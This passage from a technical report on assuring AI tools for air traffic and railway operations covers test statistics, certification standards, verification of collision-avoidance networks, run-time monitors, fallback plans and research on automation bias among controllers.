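Suppose a centre has 50,000 hours of records, including 50 hours of snow. The model's average error is 3 aircraft in normal weather and 12 in snow. Its overall average error is 3.009, so the snow has almost no effect on it. If the team sets aside a tenth of the data for testing, it will have only about five hours of snow to test on. The team needs to deliberately collect more snow data and report the snow results separately.

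#### How far test results generalise

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform on new data as well as it did on the data used to develop it. EASA asks for quantified bounds on the difference. For one finished model that the team tests on *n* fresh, independent examples, a standard bound holds with 95% confidence:

```
true error rate  ≤  test error rate + √( ln(1/0.05) / 2n )
```

With 10,000 examples, the last term is 0.012. A model that gets 2% of the test forecasts wrong should therefore get no more than about 3.2% wrong in service. This holds only if the examples are independent and conditions in service match those in the test set.

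A bound based on the training data is much weaker, because training selects whichever model fits those data best. The bound has to allow for every model that training could have selected. If there are *H* of them, a simple version is:

```
true error rate  ≤  training error rate + √( (ln H + ln(1/0.05)) / 2n )
```

A small network might have 8,320 parameters, each stored in 32 bits. With 10,000 training examples, the last term of the bound is about 304 percentage points. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, the bound is useless. With 10 million examples, the term falls to about 10 percentage points. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks, but testing on fresh data is usually more informative.

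#### Robustness and sudden changes of plan

A model is robust if small disturbances in its inputs do not cause large or harmful changes in its output. If a one-knot change in the reported wind moves a forecast from 34 aircraft to 44, the model is probably responding to something other than the wind. Testers check robustness by adding small errors to real inputs, removing readings and delaying data.

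The test is harder to define for an optimiser because a small change in the facts can change which plan is best. In the earlier railway example, a half-minute difference in train A's arrival changed which train should go first. The requirement should therefore limit the harm that a sudden change of plan could do. For example, an optimiser might have to keep the order of two trains fixed once a driver has started to act on it.

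### The unfinished joint standard

EUROCAE and SAE International are turning learning assurance into an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for equipment on aircraft and on the ground. Developers could use it to show authorities in several countries that they have met the requirements, as they already do with existing software standards.

Publication of the standard has slipped several times. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* slides (2025) gave a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

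The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning in models that do not change in service. In air traffic management, it will cover software up to SWAL 2, but EASA's 2024 concept paper initially excludes AI at that level. A developer with a SWAL 2 function should ask the authority which limit applies before relying on the standard.

Reinforcement learning will have to wait for a second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps by 30 June 2027.

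#### Process or product

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants each applicant to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to input changes and its behaviour outside the intended domain. The applicant would then show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

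The FAA has a good point, because a team can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor forecasting model. But measurements alone are weak evidence of how a model will handle rare events that never appear in the tests. A good process makes some causes of failure less likely, such as mislabelled data or an untested conversion. An operator buying a flow tool should ask for evidence of both the development process and the model's measured performance.

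The FAA has tried its approach on a small project. Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to replace a slower algorithm that recommends cruising levels to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence the company would need, including the network's design, training data, intended conditions and test results. The function has one of the lowest assurance levels, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The project is a useful precedent for an advisory tool with a narrow task, but is of little help in assessing a program that reroutes traffic across a region.

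#### Railway safety functions

Railways appear to have no published equivalent of ED-324. EN 50128, the European standard for railway signalling software, advised against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 1 to 4. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023 but does not provide a complete assurance process for learned models.

Much of the railway research concerns driverless trains, which need to recognise people and objects on the track. In Germany, a consortium led by Siemens began the safe.trAIn project in 2022 to work on the safety case for such trains. Interlockings are poorly suited to machine learning because engineers can already write down which routes conflict. A railway can still use the steps of learning assurance as a guide for a dispatching tool.

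### What simulation can and can't test

Simulation lets testers try dangerous or rare situations without endangering anyone, and run different versions of a tool through the same storm. They can also add a failed radio, a closed runway or a late train at any point.

Running more simulations reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of mistakes in the simulator. Suppose a separation program completes three million simulated conflicts without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million. Suppose also that the simulator assumes pilots always respond promptly, but in reality one response in 1,000 is very late and the program fails in 1% of those cases. The real failure rate is at least one in 100,000, ten times the estimated limit, and another three million runs of the same simulator would not reveal it.

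Replaying recorded traffic avoids some of these mistakes, but it can't show what would have happened if the tool's proposals had been followed. For example, a flow tool might propose rerouting 12 flights that kept to their original routes. Controllers might have refused some of the reroutes, and other airlines might have moved into the space the flights left. Testers have to model those reactions or limit their conclusions to the quality of the forecast.

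Developers can make simulation more useful by comparing it with recordings they did not use to build it, varying uncertain values such as response times, and searching for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) describes one such search, in which a program chose disturbances that led simulated aircraft towards a near mid-air collision, favouring those likely to occur. This method finds plausible failures much faster than random testing, but a search that finds none doesn't prove there are none.

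#### Project Bluebird's control agents

Project Bluebird's simulator, a digital twin of the London Area Control Centre, draws on data from more than 20 million flights.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes one of the agents the project has trained there. The agent receives the direction, distance and height difference of nearby aircraft, each aircraft's deviation from its route, and the time since the last instruction. It proposes a turn or a change of altitude. It is rewarded for keeping aircraft safely separated, keeping them close to their planned routes, and avoiding excessive or repeated instructions.

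The agent is small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 8,320 parameters. Its training method, proximal policy optimisation, changes the policy in small steps so that one bad update does not ruin it. A second network estimates how much reward to expect. A sudden fall in that estimate might warn a controller that the situation is getting worse, but researchers have not yet established how well such a fall corresponds to a real loss of safety margin.

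An agent would have to pass the project's trainee exams, called Machine Basic Training, before it could be tried on live traffic. Qualified assessors grade safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A rules-based agent has come close to passing. The description of the reinforcement-learning agent is inconsistent about whether it has taken the exams. It states that the agent has completed the assessment, but later mentions only rules-based and optimisation agents as having taken it. The reinforcement-learning agent is still in simulation, and its supervised trial in live airspace is a hypothetical scenario.

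Using a human exam makes the results easy for controllers to understand, but examiners can test a trainee on a limited number of exercises because they know much about how people learn. A trainee who handles 20 varied conflicts well will probably handle a similar one, but a network may not, especially if live data arrive late or with gaps that the simulator never produced. The exam is a sensible minimum requirement for an agent, though passing it would be weaker evidence than it is for a person.

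### What mathematicians proved about ACAS X

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. Its best-known use in this field concerns ACAS X, which the FAA developed as a successor to TCAS. Engineers wrote the rules in TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they described how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table, which the equipment consults in flight.

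*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin and colleagues, 2015) identifies the positions and speeds from which each type of advice is safe. It proves this mathematically for continuous movement, so the result does not depend on a sample of test flights. The paper also compares the proven conditions with the actual ACAS X table, and reports situations where the system gave advice that the proof did not support.

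The proof applies only if the pilot responds within a stated time and with at least a stated acceleration, and the other aircraft moves as modelled. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, so a proof of this kind would not have covered that flight.

#### Proofs about neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, had tables of about two gigabytes, too large for some equipment. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks that give nearly the same advice and together take up less than three megabytes. Each network uses five numbers, which describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, to score five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

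Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Their program rules out whole groups of patterns at once, so it doesn't have to check most of them individually.

They proved, for example, that many of the networks never advise "no action" within a specified range of situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Another network was supposed to either repeat or cancel its advice after advising a weak left turn, if the vertical distance between the aircraft was large. The program found an input for which the network did neither, and random tests could easily have missed that input.

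These results concern one piece of advice at a time, so they do not show that a series of them will keep two aircraft apart. A proof may also not hold for the installed program, because proofs often assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this rounding to construct inputs that made verified networks give wrong answers.

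#### Current limits

Verification programs have improved considerably since 2017. Problems in the annual VNN-COMP competition now include image networks with millions of parameters, and in one case more than 100 million. But the proofs for these networks usually cover only small changes to a single image. Proving something about every situation a network might meet is much harder, even if the network is small, so size alone is a poor guide to what engineers can prove.

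*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

These methods cannot handle a whole traffic network. ACAS Xu compares two aircraft using five numbers, whereas a regional flow plan may involve thousands of flights. If each of 1,000 flights had only two possible departure times, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible plans. The result also depends on how pilots, controllers and airlines react, which nobody can describe as precisely as the motion of an aircraft.

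It is also less clear what to prove, because engineers can define a near mid-air collision in feet, but no formula fully captures when a controller has too much to do. Engineers can still prove narrower properties, such as that a model never predicts a negative number of aircraft, or that its forecast doesn't fall when its input includes one more flight bound for the sector. Checking each plan as the tool produces it is often easier than proving that every possible plan will be sound.

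### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tool has a probability *p* of failing in any one trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05     so     p ≈ 3 / n
```

If a tool has no failures in 1,000 trials, its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence (the rule of three). An agent that passes 20 exam exercises could still fail about 14% of similar ones.

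NATS's flight-plan program processed 15 million plans without a failure before August 2023. If those plans were independent trials, that record supports a failure rate below one in five million, which would still allow a failure about every 20 months.

The same calculation works for hours of operation:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
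|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Testing more copies at once helps only if they run the same version in conditions that vary independently. A hundred copies that face the same storm with the same weather file add much less evidence than the table suggests. If developers retrain the model every month, they can't simply add together the hours from different versions. If they observe one failure, the test has to be more than half as long again, because the multiplier used to calculate its length rises from 3 to about 4.7.

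The estimated rate of harmful advice can depend heavily on what counts as a trial. In an invented example, a flow tool makes 200 recommendations a day for a year, and none of the 73,000 causes harm. Counting each recommendation as a trial suggests that fewer than one in 24,000 is harmful. But if the tool gives harmful advice only when it misreads a storm, each storm should count as one trial. With 36 storms in the year, the tool's misreading rate could still be as high as about 8%. The record also leaves out any harmful advice that somebody corrected without reporting it.

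Testing becomes more practical when the tool does not have to provide all the safety itself. Suppose the whole operation may have no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and an independent barrier stops 999 out of 1,000 of the tool's dangerous errors. The tool then needs a rate below one in 10,000 hours, which ten units could demonstrate by running for about four months without a failure. About 3,000 successful trials would be enough to test the barrier, provided they include the conditions in which the tool is most likely to fail.

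## Keep independent safety systems and a fallback

A barrier that stops most of a tool's dangerous errors makes the tool's own failure rate much easier to prove. This is why the main design in this field pairs a complex optimiser, which proposes plans, with a simpler, separately assured system that can reject any unsafe plan. The simpler system only has to detect plans that break a limit, not find or recognise good ones, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly.

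### A bad command on the railway

Suppose a dispatching program tries to send train B through a junction while train A is still crossing it.

1. The program requests a route for B.
2. The interlocking checks whether the track is clear, the points are in position and no other train has a conflicting route. A's route conflicts, so the interlocking rejects the request and B's signal stays red.
3. If B's driver misses the red signal, automatic train protection applies the brakes.

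Germany's planned rail traffic management system separates planning from train protection. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Capacity & Traffic Management System (CTMS)* describes a planner that relies mainly on reinforcement learning. Its schedules include requests to move points and to clear trains to run, which go to the train protection system. After a disruption, the prototype can reschedule 30 to 35 trains in well under a minute. No dispatcher could check every movement that quickly, so the protection system has to be able to reject an unsafe one without human help.

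Train protection covers a specific set of dangers. In the United States, positive train control must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, entry into an established work zone, and movement over points in the wrong position, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC System Information*. Some lines don't have this equipment. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) puts US coverage at 57,536 route-miles, consisting of busier freight lines, designated routes for hazardous materials and major passenger lines.

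| Error in the dispatching plan | Interlocking | Train protection |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting routes for two trains | Rejects the second route | Brakes a train that goes beyond its permitted movement |
| A timing that requires excess speed | No effect | Brakes the train |
| A platform change that causes a crush | No effect | No effect |
| A hold that leaves a train in a tunnel | No effect | No effect |
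| A missing speed restriction | No effect | Enforces the wrong limit |

The equipment doesn't stop the last three errors because it checks train movements against its own data. A train standing in a tunnel is safe by that test, even if the passengers are in the dark and getting hot. If a temporary speed restriction is lost from the data, as on the Cambrian line, train protection will enforce the ordinary limit.

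Crowding can kill people even when every train movement is safe. On 15 February 2025, a crush at New Delhi station killed 20 people, according to the railway police inquiry reported in Firstpost's *New Delhi stampede*. The inquiry blamed two conflicting announcements about the same train. Zee News reports that the first sent passengers to platform 12 and the second, within three minutes, sent them to platform 16. Indian Railways had denied making the second announcement, so the cause is disputed. Scroll reports that delays to 15 trains may have added to the crowd. An interlocking would allow a late platform change if the track was clear, so a dispatching tool needs its own limits on platform changes and crowding. Staff must also be able to keep passengers off a full platform.

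### A bad reroute in the air

The flow tool in the earlier example sent 12 flights into a sector without counting eight others. Four barriers can still prevent a collision. Sector staff can divide the sector between two controllers or ask for fewer flights. The controller can turn aircraft away from each other or change their height. If the controller misses a conflict, software that projects the aircraft's paths sounds an alert. Finally, collision avoidance equipment on board can instruct the crews to manoeuvre.

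The collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025 shows how all four can fail at the same time. No AI tool was involved, but a flow problem contributed. In *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Jennifer Homendy (2026), who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told the Senate that arrivals did not have the spacing requested from the approach control facility, so the tower moved some of them to runway 33. Their path crossed a helicopter route. Only 5–7% of arrivals from the south had used that runway in the previous year, and the helicopter crew probably looked for the airliner in the wrong place.

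- **Sector staff:** one controller was handling both airliners and helicopters. Enough staff were on duty to separate the two jobs, but the supervisor did not do so. He later said there had been only one helicopter at a time, although the traffic had included five at one point.
- **Controller:** about 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequency. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" earlier with ten. The helicopter crew told him they could see the airliner, so he relied on them to avoid it.
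- **Conflict alert:** it sounded about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but a radio transmission from the helicopter blocked that instruction. He did not give either crew the standard safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an action to take.
- **Collision avoidance:** the airliner's equipment worked as designed, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), but could not issue instructions to climb or descend at such a low altitude.

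A conflict alert is also a weaker barrier than it looks, because it works only if the controller acts on it. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. An alert draws attention to the danger, but 20 seconds leaves the controller little time to understand it, speak to a crew and wait for the aircraft to respond.

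### Why aviation relies more on people

A train runs on a fixed track and can usually stop safely. Engineers can list every conflicting pair of routes at a junction, and when the interlocking rejects a route, the train waits. An aircraft can't wait in the same way, so if software rejects its route, somebody has to find another that avoids the weather, terrain and other traffic and that the crew can fly with the fuel they have.

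Aviation needs people who can improvise when a plan fails, but an operator that adds a traffic optimiser should not treat a busy controller as equivalent to a railway interlocking. Even the proofs about the collision avoidance system ACAS X depend on how the pilot responds.

### Checking the optimiser while it runs

A run-time monitor checks a system's behaviour while it is in service. *GURU* (2026) traces the best-known arrangement, Simplex, to work by Lui Sha in 2001. In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the system. When a monitor detects that the system is nearing the limit of safe operation, a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified controller before the system crosses that limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to restrict what a learned controller may do, since engineers can't fully verify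 it.

A small program could monitor an air traffic flow tool by recounting the flights in each sector under the proposed plan, using its own traffic data. If a sector exceeds its limit, the program rejects the plan. Keeping the previous plan may not be safe, because a storm may have moved since it was made. The designers therefore need a simple alternative that is always available, such as holding all departures routed through that sector.

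The monitor must also act early enough for the alternative to work. Suppose a manager needs three minutes to replace a rejected reroute, the airline needs four to pass on the new one, and the crew need two to enter it. The monitor then has to reject the original at least nine minutes before the flight reaches its last turning point.

#### Limits inside the optimiser

Engineers can also prevent an optimiser from considering unsafe choices. In reinforcement learning, they often use an action mask, which removes certain actions before the program chooses. This is stricter than a penalty, which only discourages those actions. The dispatching program by Castagna and colleagues uses a mask to leave only the moves that are feasible at a train's current position, given nearby conflicts.

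A mask can also remove useful choices. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tests masks on a program that stores and retrieves items in lanes at a paint shop. One mask removes impossible moves, while others impose rules of thumb, such as retrieving an item whenever possible. A traffic tool should keep these two kinds of mask separate. A rule of thumb that works on ordinary days could remove the only good option during a closure, so staff should be able to switch it off, but they should not be able to do the same with a separation limit.

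If the mask removes every option, the designers should have the tool report that it has no acceptable plan, early enough for staff to act. A firm limit inside the optimiser is still not an independent barrier, because a tool that has failed to count eight flights will allow a plan that overloads the sector.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

A monitor can check whether the model's inputs fall within its operational design domain. The simplest check compares each input with an allowed range. Another measures how far the combination of inputs is from the training data. A monitor can also compare the model's forecast with a simpler calculation and raise an alarm if they differ too much. None of these checks detects every bad forecast, since a model can be wrong even in familiar conditions.

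The alarm threshold involves a trade-off. In an invented example, a monitor watches a sector for 1,000 hours, 10 of them unfamiliar. Each alarm reduces the number of flights in the sector from 50 to 35 for an hour.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar hours detected | 9 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar hours missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms in the other 990 hours | About 50 (5%) | About 10 (1%) |
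| Flights displaced by false alarms | 750 | 150 |

With the sensitive setting, about 85% of alarms are false. Staff who see this many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, and managers may ask engineers to raise the threshold.

Conventional aviation alerts already involve a trade-off between nuisance alarms and missed warnings. Conflict alerts were common at the Washington tower, and Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, lists desensitisation as a concern. The alerts also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. In aircraft, some collision avoidance alerts are designed to switch off near the ground to prevent nuisance alarms, according to AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision*. This reduces distractions during landing but also reduces protection, and the airliner was low enough to be affected.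 The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether a newer system, ACAS Xa, could give alerts at lower altitudes.

A monitor that is too simple can also reduce performance. One that allows at most 20 aircraft in a sector would reject a plan with 22 cruising in parallel, even if the controller could handle them easily. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck in autonomous systems. Designers normally bar monitors from using the output of machine learning, because an error in the model could then disable the check on it. The paper derives conditions under which a monitor can use that output without losing its safety guarantee. Its main application is autonomous vehicles, so a traffic authority would have to show that the same conditions hold for its own tool.

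### Fallback: reduce the traffic first

If an optimiser lets staff handle more traffic, they can't simply take over the same traffic when it fails. Suppose a sector handles 50 flights an hour with the tool and 35 without it, and flights normally take off 40 minutes before they enter the sector. When the tool fails, the centre immediately stops further departures above the manual limit. The flights due in the next 40 minutes are already in the air:

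```
flights on their way       50 × 40/60  ≈  33
manual capacity            35 × 40/60  ≈  23
flights above capacity                 ≈  10
```

Controllers would have to hold or reroute about ten flights while learning to work without the tool. To reduce this load, the centre could keep a second controller ready to divide the sector, or normally accept only 42 flights an hour, which would cut the excess to about five. It could also design the tool so that its last good data supports full traffic for another 40 minutes. In general, the fallback must handle full traffic until controllers can reduce it.

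NATS had some of this protection when a flight data server failed at its Swanwick centre on 12 December 2014. It reduced traffic to keep the operation safe, held it steady, and then began to recover, a principle described in *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Controllers could continue for up to an hour with flight data that gradually became out of date. They had to coordinate more by voice, which greatly increased their workload, but the enquiry panel found no evidence that aircraft had come closer than the separation minimum. NATS (2015) said the enquiry had confirmed that reducing capacity was appropriate.

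The fallback still had weaknesses. Staff were unsure for about 40 minutes which system had failed, and stopped more departures than the procedure required. Heathrow ran short of parking space because aircraft already in the air kept landing while departing aircraft could not leave. The enquiry also credited the fast response partly to experienced controllers and engineers who happened to be in the building on a Friday afternoon, and a fallback plan should not depend on their being there by chance.

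Service returned after an hour, initially at 75% of the capacity of the open sectors. In the illustration, that would be about 38 flights an hour, so a second failure would leave controllers with only slightly more traffic than they could handle by hand. This caution was justified at Swanwick, because engineers began to restore traffic before they had found the underlying fault. At 20:45, after the last restriction had ended, they realised that the system could still fail in the same way.

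### When barriers share a weakness

Layers of protection often share data, power, networks or staff, so counting them exaggerates their value. The Swanwick failure supports this point. The main server had a backup, but NATS intended it for hardware faults. A programmer had used a limit of 151 controller and supervisor roles instead of 193. When the number in use first reached 153, a routine command at a workstation triggered the fault and shut down the main server. The backup processed the same command and shut down too. NATS's flight-plan backup failed in the same way in 2023.

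The usual defence is design diversity, which means building the backup differently. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry's main concern about shared failures is software faults common to identical copies, and that the industry uses diversity against them. Diversity helps, but separate teams can still make related mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 programs that different people had written from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

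The risk from sharing also depends on how a barrier fails. If an interlocking loses power, its signals should go to red and trains stop, so a power supply shared with the optimiser is more of a threat to the service than to the separation of trains. Shared data is more dangerous, because both systems can accept a false position and continue normally. The failure of a shared network could disable both a flow tool and the telephones that staff need to reduce traffic. At Washington, separation and the conflict alert depended on the same overloaded controller.

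Engineers can look for these connections by tracing each barrier's data, software, power, communications and staff back to their sources. They can then disconnect a shared feed or insert false data in a simulator, and see which barriers fail together. Exercises should include staff, since two procedures may rely on the same supervisor. Tests below full capacity can miss faults. NATS's testers preferred a realistic setup with 146 roles at Swanwick, just below the number that would have revealed the fault. The enquiry recommended that NATS consider a facility for testing its next system at full capacity.

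These tests are much better at finding a dependency than at proving that none exists. Suppose two barriers each miss one dangerous error in 100. If they are independent, both should miss the same error about once in 10,000 cases. Five joint misses in 1,000 tests would be strong evidence against independence, since the expected number is 0.1. But no joint misses in 1,000 tests would show only that the rate is below about three in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate expected if the barriers are independent. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a joint miss, in conditions that include the storms and data faults most likely to affect both barriers. Without that evidence, a safety case should use a joint failure rate that allows for shared causes, instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

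## Make the human check effective

How often harmful AI advice affects traffic depends heavily on how much of it staff catch. The power to reject any recommendation, which operators often point to, only helps if staff notice which ones are bad. Research on automation shows fairly clearly when people miss its errors, but there is much less evidence on how often controllers and dispatchers miss them with the AI tools now on trial.

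### Why capable people miss bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for software flaws. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a flow manager approves a reroute into a full sector. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. The right to reject advice does not help with errors of omission, because the tool gave no advice about the problem.

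Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, in which people monitor automation less closely than they should. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automation for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Someone who has seen a tool give 500 good recommendations in a row can use their attention more efficiently elsewhere, as long as the tool continues to be right.

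In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers in a simulation with an aid that pointed out conflicts. The aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload as long as it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

Part of the reason is loss of situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that uses air traffic control as an example, describes AI that predicts flight paths so controllers don't have to simulate them in their heads. This saves effort, but a controller who hasn't worked through the paths may not notice that a proposed turn solves one conflict and creates another, which is one of the failures the framework lists. According to slides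 hosted by NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works but greater problems when it fails.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Almost all of a flow manager's or dispatcher's work is that kind of thinking. If they stop making plans by hand, they may lose the ability both to judge the tool's plans and to replace them.

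#### How far laboratory results apply to professionals

Some of the research probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. An air traffic controller responsible for two airliners has far more reason to check an AI's advice than someone paid by the task.

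The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. Many traffic tools require such extra work, because accepting a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it means drawing up another plan.

### What experiments with controllers have measured

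Most experiments with controllers and AI advice have examined whether controllers accept the advice. Few have examined whether they catch bad advice, and high acceptance can easily be mistaken for evidence that they do.

#### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In the MUFASA project, researchers recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts, disguised the traffic, and later showed each controller their own solutions as if software had produced them. The controllers rejected these solutions in 25% of cases.

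Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) looked for the reason in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a study of 14 Swedish participants. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to automation. Nine trainees received advice on two displays, one of which showed more about why a solution would work. Neither the source nor the display made much difference in the simulation, although the controllers said in questionnaires that they viewed a human source more favourably. The groups were too small to rule out a real effect, and the researchers lost part of one experienced controller's data.

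The study also tested consistency. Ten of the 14 controllers solved the same conflict the same way all four times. The other four didn't, so some of the earlier rejections may have come from people who would have chosen differently on another day. The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict. A rejection therefore meant the controller preferred another workable solution, and a manager who sees a rejection in an operational log can't assume the advice was bad.

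#### MAHALO and personalised advice

The EU-funded MAHALO project tested whether controllers respond better to advice that matches their own style. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports the main experiment, with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analyses the results of 32.

Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a program that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The proposals came in three versions:

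- **Personal:** based on how that controller had resolved the same conflict.
- **Group:** from a model trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- **Optimised:** from a reinforcement-learning program that tried to prevent a loss of separation with little deviation from the route, and used no data from the controllers.

The researchers combined each version with three levels of explanation and ran all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, so each controller completed 18 runs.

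Controllers responded better to personal advice in only some comparisons. In Sweden, they agreed with it more than with group advice in one scenario and more than with optimised advice in the other. In one of the Italian scenarios, they preferred the optimised advice. The distance between the aircraft seems to explain much of this, because controllers tended to respond better when it was close to the one they would have chosen. The target distance in the optimised advice was about 6.6 nautical miles in that Italian scenario and more than 10 in Sweden.

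The personal advice was also less personal than the researchers had intended. They had too few examples from each controller to train a reliable model, so they based the advice on patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Many controllers' solutions varied too much to show a clear pattern.

The MAHALO team concluded that personalisation can make advice more acceptable and reduce how often controllers change it. This helps when the advice is good, but a tool that imitates a controller may also imitate the controller's mistakes. If a controller habitually overlooks slow-climbing aircraft, advice that also overlooks them will look right to that controller. The experiment did not test this, because it measured responses to workable advice. In Italy, the interface let controllers change a proposal but not reject it outright.

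Controllers seem to want a real check. *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that controllers in the MAHALO project were open to using the tool but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it.

#### The digital assistants of 2025

JARVIS, a larger EU project with a budget of €15.8 million, has developed assistants for pilots, controllers and airports. It was due to run from June 2023 to May 2026, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *JARVIS* page.

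ENAC, France's civil aviation university, tested the controllers' assistant with Airbus Defence and Space in March 2025 (ENAC, 2025). Controllers with more than ten years' experience spent three days separating simulated traffic. They used a conflict detection tool on its own, with advice based on expert judgement, and with advice from an AI trained on controllers' decisions. The design is good because comparing the two kinds of advice separates the effect of the AI from the effect of having any advice. The groups were small, with only three controllers due to take part in the second session. ENAC planned more tests for May and promised results by the end of 2025, but does not appear to have published them.

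CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a study of 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025. Each pilot flew three situations in a simulator, with and without the assistant, while researchers tracked their eye movements, workload and decisions. The researchers were still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the study.

A third project, CODA, has published results. Its system estimates a controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, partly from brain activity, and proposes handing some flights to an AI when it predicts problems. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a week of simulations in Madrid with four controllers. Vigilance and situation awareness improved, fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers were still learning the system and partly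 because they had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. Four people are too few to support a staffing decision, but the workload result is a reason for caution about plans to recover the cost of an AI tool by giving each controller more traffic.

There is almost no field evidence yet on controllers checking AI advice about separation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), from Project Bluebird, says that current systems identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what the controller should do.

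### Thin evidence on railways and buses

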